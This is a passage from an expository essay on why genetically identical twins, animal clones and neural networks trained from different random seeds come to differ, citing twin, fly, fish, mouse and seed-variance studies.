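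Whether friends' ratings improve the measurement depends on what researchers want to measure. A friend may be a better judge than I am of whether I'm talkative, but I usually know my own attitudes best, because a friend knows only what has come up in conversation. If one twin doubts that God exists and has told nobody, the doubt is part of his attitude to religion, but a method that keeps only what both raters agree on would discard it as error. Adding friends' ratings of attitudes therefore probably makes twins look more alike than they are.

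Even so, the results differ between attitudes. The 2016 study by Kandler's group, which also used other people's ratings, left a remainder of 12% for authoritarianism but 34% for social dominance, and the gap is larger in the corrected Norwegian figures. The small remainder that Riemann and Kandler found for personality seems to carry over to authoritarianism but not to social dominance.

### Parents, teachers and friends

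After removing measurement error, a real difference remains between people with the same genes and the same home. The obvious explanation is different experiences. In 1987 Plomin and Denise Daniels proposed that measurable differences in siblings' surroundings, such as how their parents treat them or who their friends are, explain why children in the same family turn out so differently.

Plomin says a researcher has to show three things before concluding that, for example, parenting has this effect: that parents treat their children differently, that these differences in treatment correlate with differences in how the children turn out, and that the correlation remains when genes are held constant. The third is needed because parents may be responding to differences the children were born with.

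Turkheimer and Waldron's *Nonshared Environment* (2000) reviewed 43 studies that compared measured differences in siblings' surroundings with differences in their outcomes. The studies covered parenting, friends, teachers, relations between the siblings and factors such as birth order. The nonshared environment accounts for half or more of the variation in such outcomes, but the measured differences typically explained less than 2%, which corresponds to a correlation below about 0.14.

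Later studies have done no better. Plomin cites an analysis of 4,000 pairs of twins followed from preschool into adulthood. Parents' reports on the twins' surroundings in preschool, childhood and adolescence together predicted 0.2% of the nonshared variation in the behaviour problems the twins reported at 21.

One reason for such low figures is that differences between twins are hard to measure. Twins resemble each other, so subtracting one score from the other removes much of what is real and keeps all of the error. The reliability of the difference between two twins' scores is

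$$\frac{\text{reliability} - r}{1 - r}$$

In the worked example, the reliability of the difference between twins is 0.30 / 0.55, or 0.55. Suppose a questionnaire about parenting has the same reliability of 0.75, and twins' answers to it correlate at 0.60. The difference in their answers has a reliability of only 0.38. If real differences in parenting correlated at 0.30 with real differences between the twins, a researcher would observe a correlation of about 0.14. An influence that explained 9% of the real differences would seem to explain 2%. Poor measurement may therefore have hidden some real effects of experience, though 9% would still leave most of the difference unexplained.

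Plomin and Daniels had considered the possibility that the important influences were unsystematic events such as accidents and illnesses. They called this a "gloomy prospect" because it would probably be a dead end for research, and they suggested looking for systematic causes first. After the review, Turkheimer wrote that the gloomy prospect is true.

In his account, what an event does to a person depends on everything that has happened to them before, and the person they become affects what happens to them next. Two children can live through the same event and move in opposite directions. If so, parents could matter a great deal to how each child turns out without making their children any more alike. This influence would count as $E$ in a study, and the home's share, $C$, could be close to zero.

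Turkheimer also thinks that genes look more systematic than experience partly because identical twins exist. He imagines "identical environmental twins", people who have exactly the same experiences moment by moment. By studying them, researchers could measure the total effect of the environment as precisely as that of genes, while knowing almost nothing about how it worked. No such people exist, but two networks that learn from the same labelled examples come close.

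Plomin now takes the gloomy prospect seriously, though he doesn't think it need be gloomy. By "random" he means only that nobody can predict the influences, which may still be real and lasting. Thousands of tiny influences may add up, as thousands of genetic variants do. They would be harder to find than genes, partly because researchers can search the whole genome but have no complete list of experiences. Researchers also have no reason to expect the effects of experiences to add up.

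### Differences within identical pairs

The cleanest way to look for effects of experience is to test whether identical twins who were treated differently also turned out differently. Genes, age, sex and family income can't explain such a link, because the twins share them. In all eight earlier studies of this kind that Nikstat and Riemann list, the twin who received harsher parenting had more behaviour problems, though the correlations were mostly low. Fewer studies found that the twin who received more warmth had fewer problems.

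Nikstat and Riemann studied 1,327 identical German pairs aged about 5, 11 and 17. Children's and parents' accounts of the same parenting correlated at only 0.11 to 0.39, and parents described their treatment of the twins as more equal than the twins did. Links between parenting and behaviour are hard to interpret because an unhappy twin might describe both his own behaviour and his mother more negatively, which alone could produce a link. Plomin reports that the effects in Nikstat and Riemann's study were modest and disappeared when one person rated the parenting and another rated the child. In another study of identical twins, the effects disappeared over time.

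Comparing identical twins doesn't settle whether parents' punishment made a twin defiant or was a response to his defiance. If one twin became more defiant for reasons unrelated to his parents, and they punished him more as a result, the data would look the same as if the punishment had caused the defiance.

Other researchers have asked identical twins why they differ. *Towards a Greater Understanding of the Role of the Environment* reviews seven such studies, in which twins mentioned school experiences such as teachers and ability groups, as well as illness, accidents and stress at work. People are good at finding reasons for how their lives went, so these accounts are better as a source of ideas than as evidence of causes. The twins' accounts also differ on how much dramatic events matter. In one study that Plomin describes, researchers interviewed identical pairs in which only one twin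 had had major depression. Only one pair traced the difference to a single event, a motorcycle accident in adolescence.

Nearly all of this work concerns depression, anxiety and behaviour problems, and its findings may not apply to political and religious views. A friend who invites one twin to a church or a political meeting could plausibly change that twin's beliefs more than their anxiety. The failure to find measurable causes for behaviour problems therefore doesn't rule out measurable causes for attitudes.

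It also matters whether twins' differences last, because someone whose opinion on the death penalty changes from month to month doesn't hold a settled value. Researchers can test both twins twice, several years apart, and correlate the first gap between them with the second. If the gaps were pure error, this correlation would be zero. In the worked example, it would be 0.55 if the real differences lasted unchanged. *The Bielefeld Longitudinal Study of Adult Twins (BiLSAT)* (Kandler, Riemann and colleagues, 2012) describes a study with the right design for this, which had more than 1,100 pairs in the first of five rounds of testing between 1993 and 2009.

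Plomin argues, partly from animal studies, that such differences can last. Genetically identical fish raised alone in identical tanks swam at different speeds from the first day, and these differences predicted their speeds ten weeks later. This is useful evidence that lasting differences don't require different surroundings, but swimming speed is very different from a person's politics.

### Twins who influence each other

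Measurement error makes twins look less alike than they are. When twins influence each other, they become more alike than their genes and home alone would make them, and a researcher who doesn't know this will attribute the extra similarity to genes or the home.

Even a small influence can have a large effect. Suppose that each twin's attitude is his own tendency, $x$, plus a fraction $b$ of the other twin's attitude:

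$$Y_1 = x_1 + b\,Y_2, \qquad Y_2 = x_2 + b\,Y_1$$

If the twins' own tendencies correlate at $r_0$, their attitudes correlate at

$$r = \frac{r_0(1+b^2) + 2b}{1 + b^2 + 2b\,r_0}$$

With $r_0 = 0.45$ and $b = 0.1$, the correlation rises to about 0.60. If the twins instead try to be different from each other, so that $b = -0.1$, it falls to about 0.28. So even an effect of this size can move the estimate of $E$ from 0.55 to 0.40 or 0.72.

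*Heritability and social interaction in labor market outcomes* (Card, Rothstein and Yi, 2026) shows this problem in earnings data, using tax and census records for 44,500 pairs of American twins born between 1983 and 1990. The records didn't show which twins were identical, so the researchers used the twins' sex to estimate how many were. About half of fraternal pairs are the same sex, but 71% of all pairs in the sample were, which implies that about 59% of the same-sex pairs were identical.

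Earnings correlated at 0.543 for same-sex twins and 0.317 for opposite-sex twins, a gap of 0.226. Part of that gap could arise because some families treat boys and girls differently, so the researchers subtracted the corresponding gap for ordinary siblings, 0.121. They divided the remaining 0.105 by the extra genetic similarity of same-sex twins (half of 59%) and estimated a genetic share of 36%.

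Card and colleagues then looked at firm pay, meaning how much more or less each employer paid than others did for similar workers. Genes seemed to account for a surprisingly high 21% of the variation in this too. But 11.4% of same-sex twin pairs had worked for the same firm, about twice the rate for ordinary same-sex siblings, and twins at the same firm automatically share its pay level. When they left out every pair with an employer in common, the genetic share of firm pay fell to 7%, with a standard error of 8 points, and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The genetic share of earnings as a whole fell only from 36% to 31%.

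Leaving out those pairs may remove too much. Two brothers who both love working with engines might end up at the same garage because they have similar dispositions, not because one followed the other. Card and colleagues nonetheless treat the lower figures as their best estimates, since twins have other reasons to want to work together. They also warn that twins may influence each other's choice of education, in which case even 31% is too high.

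It is easier for twins to influence each other's politics or religion than to get each other a job. Identical twins who grew up apart had much less chance to influence each other, so they offer a partial check. The separated Minnesota twins were about as alike in their attitudes as twins who had grown up together, so mutual influence probably isn't the main reason for the resemblance. However, the samples were small and the twins had been in contact before testing, which weakens this check.

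## How identical genomes grow into different brains

Chance starts to make identical twins' brains differ before birth. Biologists use the term developmental noise for random variation in how a body and brain grow that neither genes nor identifiable surroundings explain. Twin studies count it as part of $E$. After removing measurement error, researchers have traced little of the remaining difference between twins to parents or friends, and developmental noise may account for some of it.

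### How chance gets into a growing brain

A human brain has tens of billions of nerve cells, most of them with thousands of connections, so a genome of three billion letters can't list every connection. The genome sets rules for how cells divide, move and connect, and the same rules can produce different results. This is why identical twins have different fingerprints and freckles. According to Slate Star Codex, only about a fifth of left-handers' identical twins are also left-handed, compared with roughly a tenth of all people.

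Chance affects how a cell reads its genes. A cell copies each gene into working molecules in irregular bursts, partly because it has only two copies of most genes to read from. If a cell makes $n$ molecules on average, and each appears independently of the others, the number typically varies by about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the average. That is 1% for 10,000 molecules, 10% for 100 and over 30% for 10, and bursts make the variation larger. *Family-based selection* cites a study in which 23% of genes differed in activity among genetically identical fruit flies reared in essentially identical conditions.

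Small differences in gene activity can determine which type a young cell becomes. Neighbouring cells often start out equal, and each produces signals that hold the other back from becoming a particular type. If one cell happens to produce slightly more signal, it holds its neighbour back more, the neighbour holds it back less, and the difference grows until the two become different types. The genome encodes this process, called lateral inhibition, which roughly sets how many cells of each type form but doesn't determine which cell becomes which type.

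Nerve fibres then grow towards their targets. The tip of a fibre pushes out thin protrusions and pulls them back, and where the fibre ends up depends partly on which protrusion happens to make contact. *Driver lines for studying associative learning in Drosophila* reports unusual cases from images of more than 6,000 fly brains. In one brain, a fibre had crossed to the wrong side and still found the matching target there. Another had two copies of a nerve cell that normally occurs once on each side. *Asymmetric activity of NetrinB controls laterality of the Drosophila brain* describes a group of nerve cells that connects to only the right-hand structure of a pair in about 95% of ordinary flies, and to both structures in the other 5%.

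Growing nervous systems also damp out many fluctuations, so most of these accidents probably make no difference to behaviour. The effects of some may grow, though, once the brain starts to control what an animal does. A twin who happens to be slightly less shy at two may talk to more people, get used to strangers sooner, and be much less shy at ten. Developmental noise and experience both contribute to that difference, so it makes little sense to ask which caused it.

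### Mutations and the womb

Two other things can make identical twins differ before birth, and neither counts as developmental noise.

Few mutations arise after the egg splits, about five per pair in Jonsson and colleagues' study. The earlier a mutation happens, the more of the body it reaches. One that arises in a twin's first cell division ends up in about half of that twin's cells, potentially including half of those in the brain. But only one or two percent of the genome codes for proteins, so if five mutations landed at random, at least one would fall in protein-coding DNA in only about one pair in thirteen. Mutations elsewhere can also matter, by changing when genes are active, though most probably do little. Mutations could therefore explain a large difference in a few pairs, but they are unlikely to explain why twins in general disagree about religion or the death penalty.

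Conditions in the womb can also differ between twins. Identical twins often share a placenta, and one may get more blood through it than the other. This is an environmental difference, even though it arises before birth. The mother's diet or stress affects both twins, so it mostly makes them alike, unless they respond to it differently.

Identical twins also develop different epigenetic marks, chemical tags on DNA that affect which genes are active, and these differences grow with age. Slate Star Codex admits that pointing to them "seems to be passing the buck", because something must have made the tags differ. Random gene activity, conditions in the womb and later life could all do this, so epigenetic differences are better seen as a way of storing the effects of other causes than as a separate cause.

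### Flies whose wiring predicts their path

The best evidence that developmental noise can change behaviour comes from fruit flies. In an experiment published in 2020, Linneweber and colleagues placed single flies in an arena between two black stripes, with a ring of water that kept the flies from reaching either one. Flies in this situation walk back and forth between the stripes, some almost straight and others wandering. TheScienceBreaker's *What makes us different* summarizes the experiment for general readers.

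A fly's wandering score on one day correlated at about 0.75 with its score on another day, so wandering is a lasting trait. It doesn't seem to be inherited. The researchers bred from the flies that walked straightest and from those that wandered most, and the two sets of offspring had the same range of scores. Highly inbred strains, whose members are nearly identical genetically, varied as much as ordinary flies.

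The researchers then tested 103 flies and imaged their brains, focusing on the dorsal cluster neurons. These visual cells send their fibres to the opposite side of the brain, where each fibre ends in one of two regions. The number of these cells varied from 22 to 68, and the left and right sides of the same brain often had different wiring. Flies with more lopsided wiring in one of the two regions, the medulla, wandered less. The correlation was −0.67, so lopsidedness accounted for about 45% of the variation in wandering.

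The researchers had compared 36 measures of behaviour with 37 of anatomy, and the strongest of more than 1,300 correlations is usually somewhat exaggerated. But in a sample of 103 flies, chance alone would almost never produce one this strong. They also tested whether the wiring caused the behaviour. When they stopped the cells from signalling, the correlation disappeared (−0.002). When they covered one eye, which makes vision lopsided in another way, the 20 flies they had picked for wandering a lot walked straighter. Those flies might have improved on a second test anyway, but the average across all 79 flies also improved.

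Noise during development probably explains why the left and right halves of a fly's brain are wired differently. The two halves share a genome, an egg, a temperature and a diet, so none of these can easily explain the difference. The way a fly walks can't have caused it either, because the wiring doesn't change in adult flies.

Preferring one smell to another is a little closer to holding a value than walking towards a stripe is. *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila* examines why genetically identical flies raised in the same conditions prefer different smells. Part of the reason is variation in one set of connections between nerve cells on the pathway that processes smells. So two flies with the same inborn rule about which outcomes are good could develop different preferences if the same smell registers differently in their brains. The researchers say that the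 ultimate source of the randomness "remains a mystery". Their candidates range from the jostling of molecules by heat to how full the flies' food container was, which would be a difference in surroundings.

### Clones raised alone

Researchers can control surroundings more tightly with fish. The Amazon molly, an all-female species, needs sperm from a related species to start its eggs developing, but the offspring are clones of their mother. The young need no parental care, so researchers can put each one in its own tank on the day it is born.

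To measure how far animals differ in a lasting way, biologists test each one several times and calculate its behaviour's repeatability:

$$R = \frac{V_I}{V_I + V_W}$$

$V_I$ is the variance between individuals in their usual behaviour, and $V_W$ is the variance within individuals from one test to the next. Across many animal studies, $R$ averages 0.37. If genes and surroundings were the only causes of lasting differences, $R$ should be close to 0 in clones raised in the same conditions.

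Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, separated some mollies at birth and let others live in groups of four for 7 or 28 days before separating them. At seven weeks, they put each fish in an open tank four times and measured how far it swam in five minutes. Repeatability was 0.35 for the fish separated at birth (95% interval 0.13 to 0.52), 0.35 for those separated after 7 days and 0.29 for those separated after 28 days. Living with others had no detectable effect on how much the fish differed, though with 31 or 32 fish per condition, the study may have been too small to detect a moderate one.

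By seven weeks, small differences in temperature, food or smells in the water could have added up. In *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022) therefore photographed 26 fish from their first day, every three seconds, 11 hours a day, for ten weeks. On the first day, the repeatability of swimming speed from hour to hour was already 0.65 (0.48 to 0.80). Differences on that day predicted differences ten weeks later, and the differences widened as the fish grew. The researchers point out that the fish may have had different experiences in the few hours between birth and their transfer to the tanks.

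A larger study complicates this picture. *Born This Way* (Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues, 2026) followed 107 clonal mollies from 13 mothers for their first four weeks. Half of each brood lived in water that flowed past a predatory fish. The researchers fed the predator a small molly twice a week so that the water would smell of predation. The table shows how the researchers divided the variation in two behaviours.

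| Source of variation | Swimming speed | Time near shelter |
|---|---|---|
| Which mother the fish had | 66% (37% to 89%) | 2% (under 1% to 8%) |
| Lasting differences between individual fish | 6% (2% to 11%) | 27% (21% to 32%) |
| Variation within each fish (the remainder) | about 28% | about 71% |

The mothers were also clones kept in similar conditions, yet they had very different effects on how fast their offspring swam. A mother's own swimming speed did not predict her effect. The researchers suggest that hormones, nutrients in the eggs or epigenetic marks might be responsible. Siblings were also born in the same breeding tank, which may account for some of the effect. In either case, a difference present at birth in genetically identical animals need not be developmental noise.

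Laskowski and colleagues found no effect of mothers, but their study had only eight mothers and 26 fish. Gallagher and colleagues think their larger sample let them better separate the effects of mothers from differences between individuals, and that this partly explains their much lower repeatability for swimming speed. If so, some of what looked like noise in the earlier work was a difference between mothers. This is less of a concern for time spent near shelter, because mothers explained almost none of its variation.

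The smell of a predator made the fish slower and kept them closer to shelter, but they differed from one another as much as the fish in clean water did. Gallagher and colleagues take this as a sign that individuality starts before birth. Their data fit that explanation, but repeatability was low on the first day and rose over the four weeks, which would also be expected if small experiences after birth added up. Part of the rise, however, came from individual fish becoming more consistent rather than from the fish becoming more different from one another.

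*Genetic and environmental sources of behavioural individuality* (Sweep, Royauté and Dochtermann, 2026) compared about 190 crickets from five highly inbred lines with 50 from a line that had kept its genetic variety. Each cricket was tested up to three times for how far it walked in an open arena. Repeatability was 0.15 in the inbred crickets and 0.41 in the others, and $V_I$ was about a third as large in the inbred crickets. In three of the inbred lines, lasting differences between crickets were close to zero. The data were collected for another purpose, and the two groups came from different wild populations, so this is only a rough test. It suggests that large differences between clones, like those in the molly, are not inevitable. Clonal species may even have evolved to produce varied offspring as a hedge against changing conditions, a hedge that other species get from mixing their genes.

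### How small differences grow

Isolating animals shows what can arise without much experience. But human twins grow up among other people, in surroundings they partly choose. The closest animal equivalent is a group of genetically identical mice sharing a complicated home.

Freund and colleagues (2013) put 40 inbred female mice in one large enclosure for three months. Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd* reprints their paper with explanatory notes. Each mouse carried a radio tag, and 20 antennas recorded where it went. From these records, the researchers calculated each mouse's roaming entropy,

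$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of time the mouse spent near antenna $i$. The number is low for a mouse that keeps to a few places and high for one that uses the whole enclosure evenly.

The researchers added up each mouse's roaming over four periods, and the variance of this running total was 22 times as large at the end as after the first period. Much of that increase could occur without any mouse changing its habits. If one mouse roams more than another by the same amount in every period, its lead is four times as large after four periods, and the variance is 16 times as large. Better evidence of divergence is that differences in the first period did not reliably predict how the mice differed afterwards. Mice that roamed more also tended to grow more new nerve cells in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation (a correlation of 0.46). The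 data cannot show whether roaming produced the new cells or the other way round.

The researchers propose that small differences in behaviour lead to different experiences, which change the brain, which changes behaviour again. A later study, *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice*, followed 38 mice in a similar enclosure for 12 weeks. Some kept roaming widely, while others settled into fewer places. But the mice also lived with one another, so their surroundings were the same only on the first day. A mouse that others chase out of a corner has different experiences from the mouse that chases it.

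Manna, Brea and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is a fundamental source of individuality*, tested the role of learning more directly. They used flies from 88 strains, with 64 genetically identical flies per strain, and put each one in a Y-shaped maze with coloured floors. For half the flies, standing on green brought a mild electric shock. These flies spent 23.3% of their time on green, compared with 29.9% for flies that were never shocked. (Chance would give 33.3%.)

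Within a strain, the scores of unshocked flies mostly followed a bell curve, while those of shocked flies often did not and were more varied by the researchers' measure. The flies' sensitivity to the shock didn't explain this. Simulated flies reproduced the pattern best when they learned from reward and punishment. Small differences at the start of the experiment could also make genetically identical flies differ more, an effect that depended on learning.

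Every shocked fly faced the same rule, and in that sense the same reward function. But a fly got a shock only when it stepped on green, so tiny differences in the flies' first few steps could lead to different habits, as with the noughts-and-crosses programs.

### How much of the human difference is noise

Researchers can't raise human clones in identical conditions, so the case that chance makes people differ has mostly rested on ruling out other explanations. Judith Rich Harris argues this way in *Why do people — even identical twins — differ from one another in personality?* She starts from two findings: growing up together seems to make identical twins no more alike, and studies have failed to trace their differences to parents or siblings. Harris thought only two explanations were left, chance and children's experiences outside the home. She had proposed in her book *The Nurture Assumption*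 that experiences outside the home shape personality, but she thought the evidence was insufficient.

Harris was referring to biological chance. She argued that if large, systematic differences in upbringing have so little effect, it is implausible that small, accidental differences in experience have a large one. She thought random physical differences in the brain were the likelier cause, almost certain to explain some of the difference between twins but very unlikely to explain all of it. In *Innate* (2018), the neurogeneticist Kevin Mitchell similarly treats chance in brain development as a third source of individual differences, alongside genes and experience.

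The argument works by elimination, so it depends on considering every alternative, and its step from large experiences to small ones looks weak. If, as Turkheimer argues, the same event can push two children in opposite directions, a study that compares averages might find no effect of strict teachers even if they had changed every child. The shocked flies are also an example of small accidents that matter because learning magnifies them. Most of the failed searches did not concern attitudes.

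The corrected Norwegian correlations, 0.84 for authoritarianism and 0.38 for social dominance, leave about 16% of the real variation in authoritarianism and about 62% in social dominance unexplained. Developmental noise, unrecorded experience, mutations and unequal conditions in the womb must together account for this remainder, so it is a rough upper limit on what noise alone could explain. The limit could be too low if twins make each other more alike, which would hide some of the differences that noise had produced.

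As a loose comparison, if $V_I$ in genetically identical crickets is a third of its normal size, the usual behaviour of two of them would correlate at about 0.66, which lies between the two human figures. But the interval around that third runs from zero to slightly more than one, so the data barely constrain the correlation. Noise can affect one behaviour much more than another, as it did in the fish, and there is no reason to expect a single figure for all human attitudes.

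No study has linked measured developmental noise in people to differences in their values. TheScienceBreaker's summary of the fly experiment says only that it is "plausible" that chance in brain development contributes to human individuality. That seems right for temperament, but the path from a nerve fibre's position to an opinion about immigration must be long, and probably runs through temperament and a lot of experience.

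### Telling noise from unrecorded experience

Noise in early development and unrecorded experience should leave different traces over time. Suppose that the gap between two twins' attitudes begins with a variance $S$, which was there from the start, and that each year adds new events whose effects last and which contribute a variance $v$. The correlation between the gap at age $s$ and the gap at a later age $t$ is then

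$$\text{corr}(D_s, D_t) = \sqrt{\frac{S + s\,v}{S + t\,v}}$$

The table compares ages 10 and 40 and assumes no measurement error.

| What drives the twins apart | Variance of the gaps at 40, compared with 10 | Correlation between the gaps at 10 and 40 |
|---|---|---|
| An early difference that stays the same | The same | 1 |
| An early difference that grows through feedback | Larger | Close to 1 |
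| New events whose effects last | Four times as large | 0.5 |
| New events whose effects fade within a few years | The same | Close to 0 |

Laskowski's fish resemble the second row, though with a weaker link between early and later differences. The mice look more like the third row. To find out which row fits human attitudes, researchers would need to test the same identical twins several times from childhood to middle age and correct for measurement error at each age.

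A gap that appears early and lasts would still not prove that noise caused it. The researchers would have to rule out mutations by sequencing both twins, unequal conditions in the womb by comparing birth weights and placentas, and differences in very early experience. *Natural variations in maternal behavior shape anxiety and hippocampal neurogenesis in offspring* reports that mouse mothers with the same genes differ in how much they care for their young, and that these differences correlate with the pups' behaviour and production of new nerve cells. A researcher who hadn't watched the nests might have attributed the pups' differences to noise.

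The opposite mistake is also possible, because an early difference in the brain could take years to show. Five-year-olds have no view on the death penalty, so a difference between twins on that question can't be measured at that age, whatever its cause. Researchers would have to look for something that exists earlier, such as temperament or brain anatomy.

Brain anatomy is the more promising of the two. Some folds of the human cortex form before birth, and the shape of one of them predicts how well adults read. If identical twins differ in a fold like this, experience after birth can't be the reason. A direct test would be to scan identical twins as newborns, follow them for decades, and check whether differences in their brains at birth predict differences in what they come to value. Even with a single brain measure chosen in advance, the study would need about 780 pairs to have an 80% chance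 of detecting a correlation of 0.1.

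## What a random seed changes in a trained network

Some researchers have trained hundreds or even tens of thousands of copies of a network that differ only in the seed, which no one can do with a brain. Their results show when these copies agree on unfamiliar material and when they follow quite different rules.

### What the seed sets

A seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples, and usually also what the program hides or switches off at random during training. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learned by guessing words that the program had hidden at random. Many networks also train with dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step.

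Researchers don't always mean the same thing by "seed". In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that handle both pictures and text, the seed set the starting weights and dropout but not the order of the training examples. All three runs in each group therefore saw the examples in the same order, and the paper warns that the full effect of a new seed would probably be larger than the one it measured.

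Training runs with identical seeds still differ in how the hardware rounds numbers, as in the 24 runs of an image generator described earlier. These tiny differences can grow, because each step of training starts from the weights that the last step produced. Summers and Dinneen changed a single bit in a network's starting weights and found that the trained network disagreed with the original as much as one with a different seed would. Jordan repeated the experiment and got the same result, although it depended on how long the networks trained.

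Studies disagree about which random choice matters most. Of those that Jordan reviews, two found that starting weights matter more than the order of the examples, and one found the opposite. If changing a single bit can produce the full spread of results, then almost any disturbance could, and the disagreement may not matter much.

### Underspecification

Why don't all these runs end up in the same place? A network with only two weights shows one reason. Suppose it predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and that in every training example the two inputs are equal and the right answer $y$ equals them both. Any pair of weights that adds up to 1 then gives perfect answers. After each example, training changes each weight by

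$$\Delta w_i = -\eta\,(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 - y)\,x_i$$

where $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. Because $x_1 = x_2$, both weights always change by the same amount, and the gap between them never closes. A run that starts at (0.3, 0.1) ends at (0.6, 0.4), while a run that starts at (−0.2, 0.4) ends at (0.2, 0.8). Both are perfect on the training data. Given the new input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, one answers 0.6 and the other 0.2, and more training on the same kind of data would never bring them together.

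Two changes would make the two runs agree. One is to add a training example in which the inputs differ. If the right answer to the input (1, 0) is 1, both runs end with weights (1, 0). The other is weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks all the weights. With weight decay, both runs end near (0.5, 0.5), though they may both be wrong.

Here, the order of the examples affects only the speed of learning, not the final weights. In a network with several layers, the effect of an example depends on what the network has already learned, so the order can also change the final weights.

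D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argued that practical systems often have this problem. Write $R_P(f)$ for the average loss of a network $f$ on data of the training kind, $P$:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one answer. A training set-up is underspecified if it could produce many different networks with about equally low $R_P$. This is harmless as long as those networks also behave alike on other data. When they don't, something arbitrary, such as the seed, determines which behaviour the engineer gets.

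D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a mismatch between the training data and the task. In an example of such a mismatch, a network trained to recognize skin cancer from photographs came to rely heavily on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks helped to predict the labels, so the best possible network for those photographs would have to use them, and networks trained from every seed should have the same flaw.

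Training many copies can therefore distinguish the two problems. If all the copies do equally badly on a specially designed test, the training data probably favor the wrong solution. If some do well and others badly, the data don't determine which solution a copy learns. D'Amour and colleagues ran this check on systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language and predictions from health records, and found signs of underspecification in all of them. They tested the systems by comparing groups of people, changing the source of the data, and altering one detail of an input that shouldn't affect the answer.

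### One hundred BERTs and five image models

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times. That is, they took the trained network and trained it further on a narrower task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 runs started from the same copy of BERT and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small added output layer.

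On new sentence pairs like those in training, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two runs gave the same answer on 93.1% of the pairs. Two networks with that accuracy would agree on only about 72% if their mistakes were unrelated, so the runs tended to make the same mistakes.

The researchers then tested the networks on sentences designed to catch shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, so that "the doctor visited the lawyer" would imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with the subject and object swapped, the networks' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, and on one other type of sentence it ranged from 4% to 76%.

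The runs performed fairly consistently on five of the test's six broad categories. All the large variation came from the sixth, which had sentences that use the same words in a different order. Guessing would give 50%, so even the best runs had only a modest grasp of who did what to whom. The seed seems to have changed how strongly a network relied on the shortcut, while few if any networks seem to have learned the grammar properly.

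McCoy and colleagues suggest that the training data leave many solutions that are equally attractive to a learner with few built-in preferences. Researchers often picture this as a landscape in which each position is a set of weights and its height is the loss. Training moves downhill to the bottom of a valley. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues later found that the BERTs that had picked up some grammar and those that relied on the shortcut lay in different valleys. If so, more training on the same sentences would be unlikely to turn one type into the other.

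Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, found a similar split in image models trained to say whether two objects in a picture were the same or different. They took models that had already learned to match pictures with captions, fine-tuned them on pairs of random squiggles, and tested them on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects.

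The best design, a Transformer for images, was trained with five seeds. The pretrained weights were fixed, so the seed changed only the grouping and order of the training pictures. Four runs were almost perfect on all three new kinds of picture, and the fifth did much worse on all three. With an older type of network, fine-tuned on handwritten characters, three runs scored above 80% and two scored much lower. Five runs are far too few to say how common the poor outcome is. But each weak run was weak on all three tests, which suggests that it had learned something different rather than been unlucky with a few pictures.

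A random seed can also affect how well a network does arithmetic. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) tested whether networks could add numbers longer than those they had trained on. Some were nearly perfect at adding 100-digit numbers, but results varied widely between seeds. The paper compared 15 networks, one for each combination of three sets of starting weights and five orders of examples, and suggests that both the weights and the order contributed to the variation.

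### Counting or nesting

The parentheses experiment described earlier began as a workshop paper, *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024), which studied differences between seeds in their own right. The training data did not determine whether a network should count the parentheses or check that they were properly nested.

The 270 Transformers came in 18 designs, which differed in the number of layers (one, two or three), the number of attention heads (two or four) and the level of weight decay (three levels). Attention heads determine which earlier symbols the network draws on. The researchers trained each design 15 times, once for each combination of five sets of starting weights and three orders of the training data. They then tested every network on 1,000 strings that pass the counting rule but fail the nesting rule, so a network that learned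 nesting should reject them all.

Li and colleagues published a much fuller analysis of these networks in 2025. The table shows how many networks of each depth followed each rule most clearly. The remaining networks fell in between.

| Layers | Networks | Accepted every test string (counting) | Looked only at the first symbol | Rejected at least 90% (close to nesting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | 61 | 18 | 0 |
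| Two | 90 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Three | 90 | 5 | 0 | 13 |

The design matters most, so the seed's effect is easiest to see when the design stays the same. With weight decay, all 60 one-layer networks learned to count, whatever their seed. Without it, 18 of 30 followed the first-symbol rule on the test strings, and the other 12 leaned towards counting. The number of heads had no detectable effect, so the seed must account for nearly all of that split.

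The starting weights and the order of the examples mattered about equally. Changing either one alone often moved the share of rejected strings by at least 10 percentage points, and in the most extreme case by more than 90.

The researchers also trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a memory after each. Every LSTM rejected more than 60% of the test strings. None learned to count, and all were closer to nesting than to counting, though by widely varying amounts. A running memory may make it natural for a network to notice that a parenthesis has closed before any has opened. The LSTM results support McCoy and colleagues' suggestion that stronger built-in preferences would make runs more alike.

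The first-symbol rule is odd because it doesn't work on the training data. A network that used it everywhere would wrongly accept about half of the strings it should reject. Many one-layer networks seemed to use it on the test strings for a time and later dropped it. Li and colleagues think the networks learned the rule early, then learned to override it on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. Weight decay seems to remove what remains of the rule. If this is right, a trained network can keep traces of its learning history that have no visible effect until it receives unfamiliar input.

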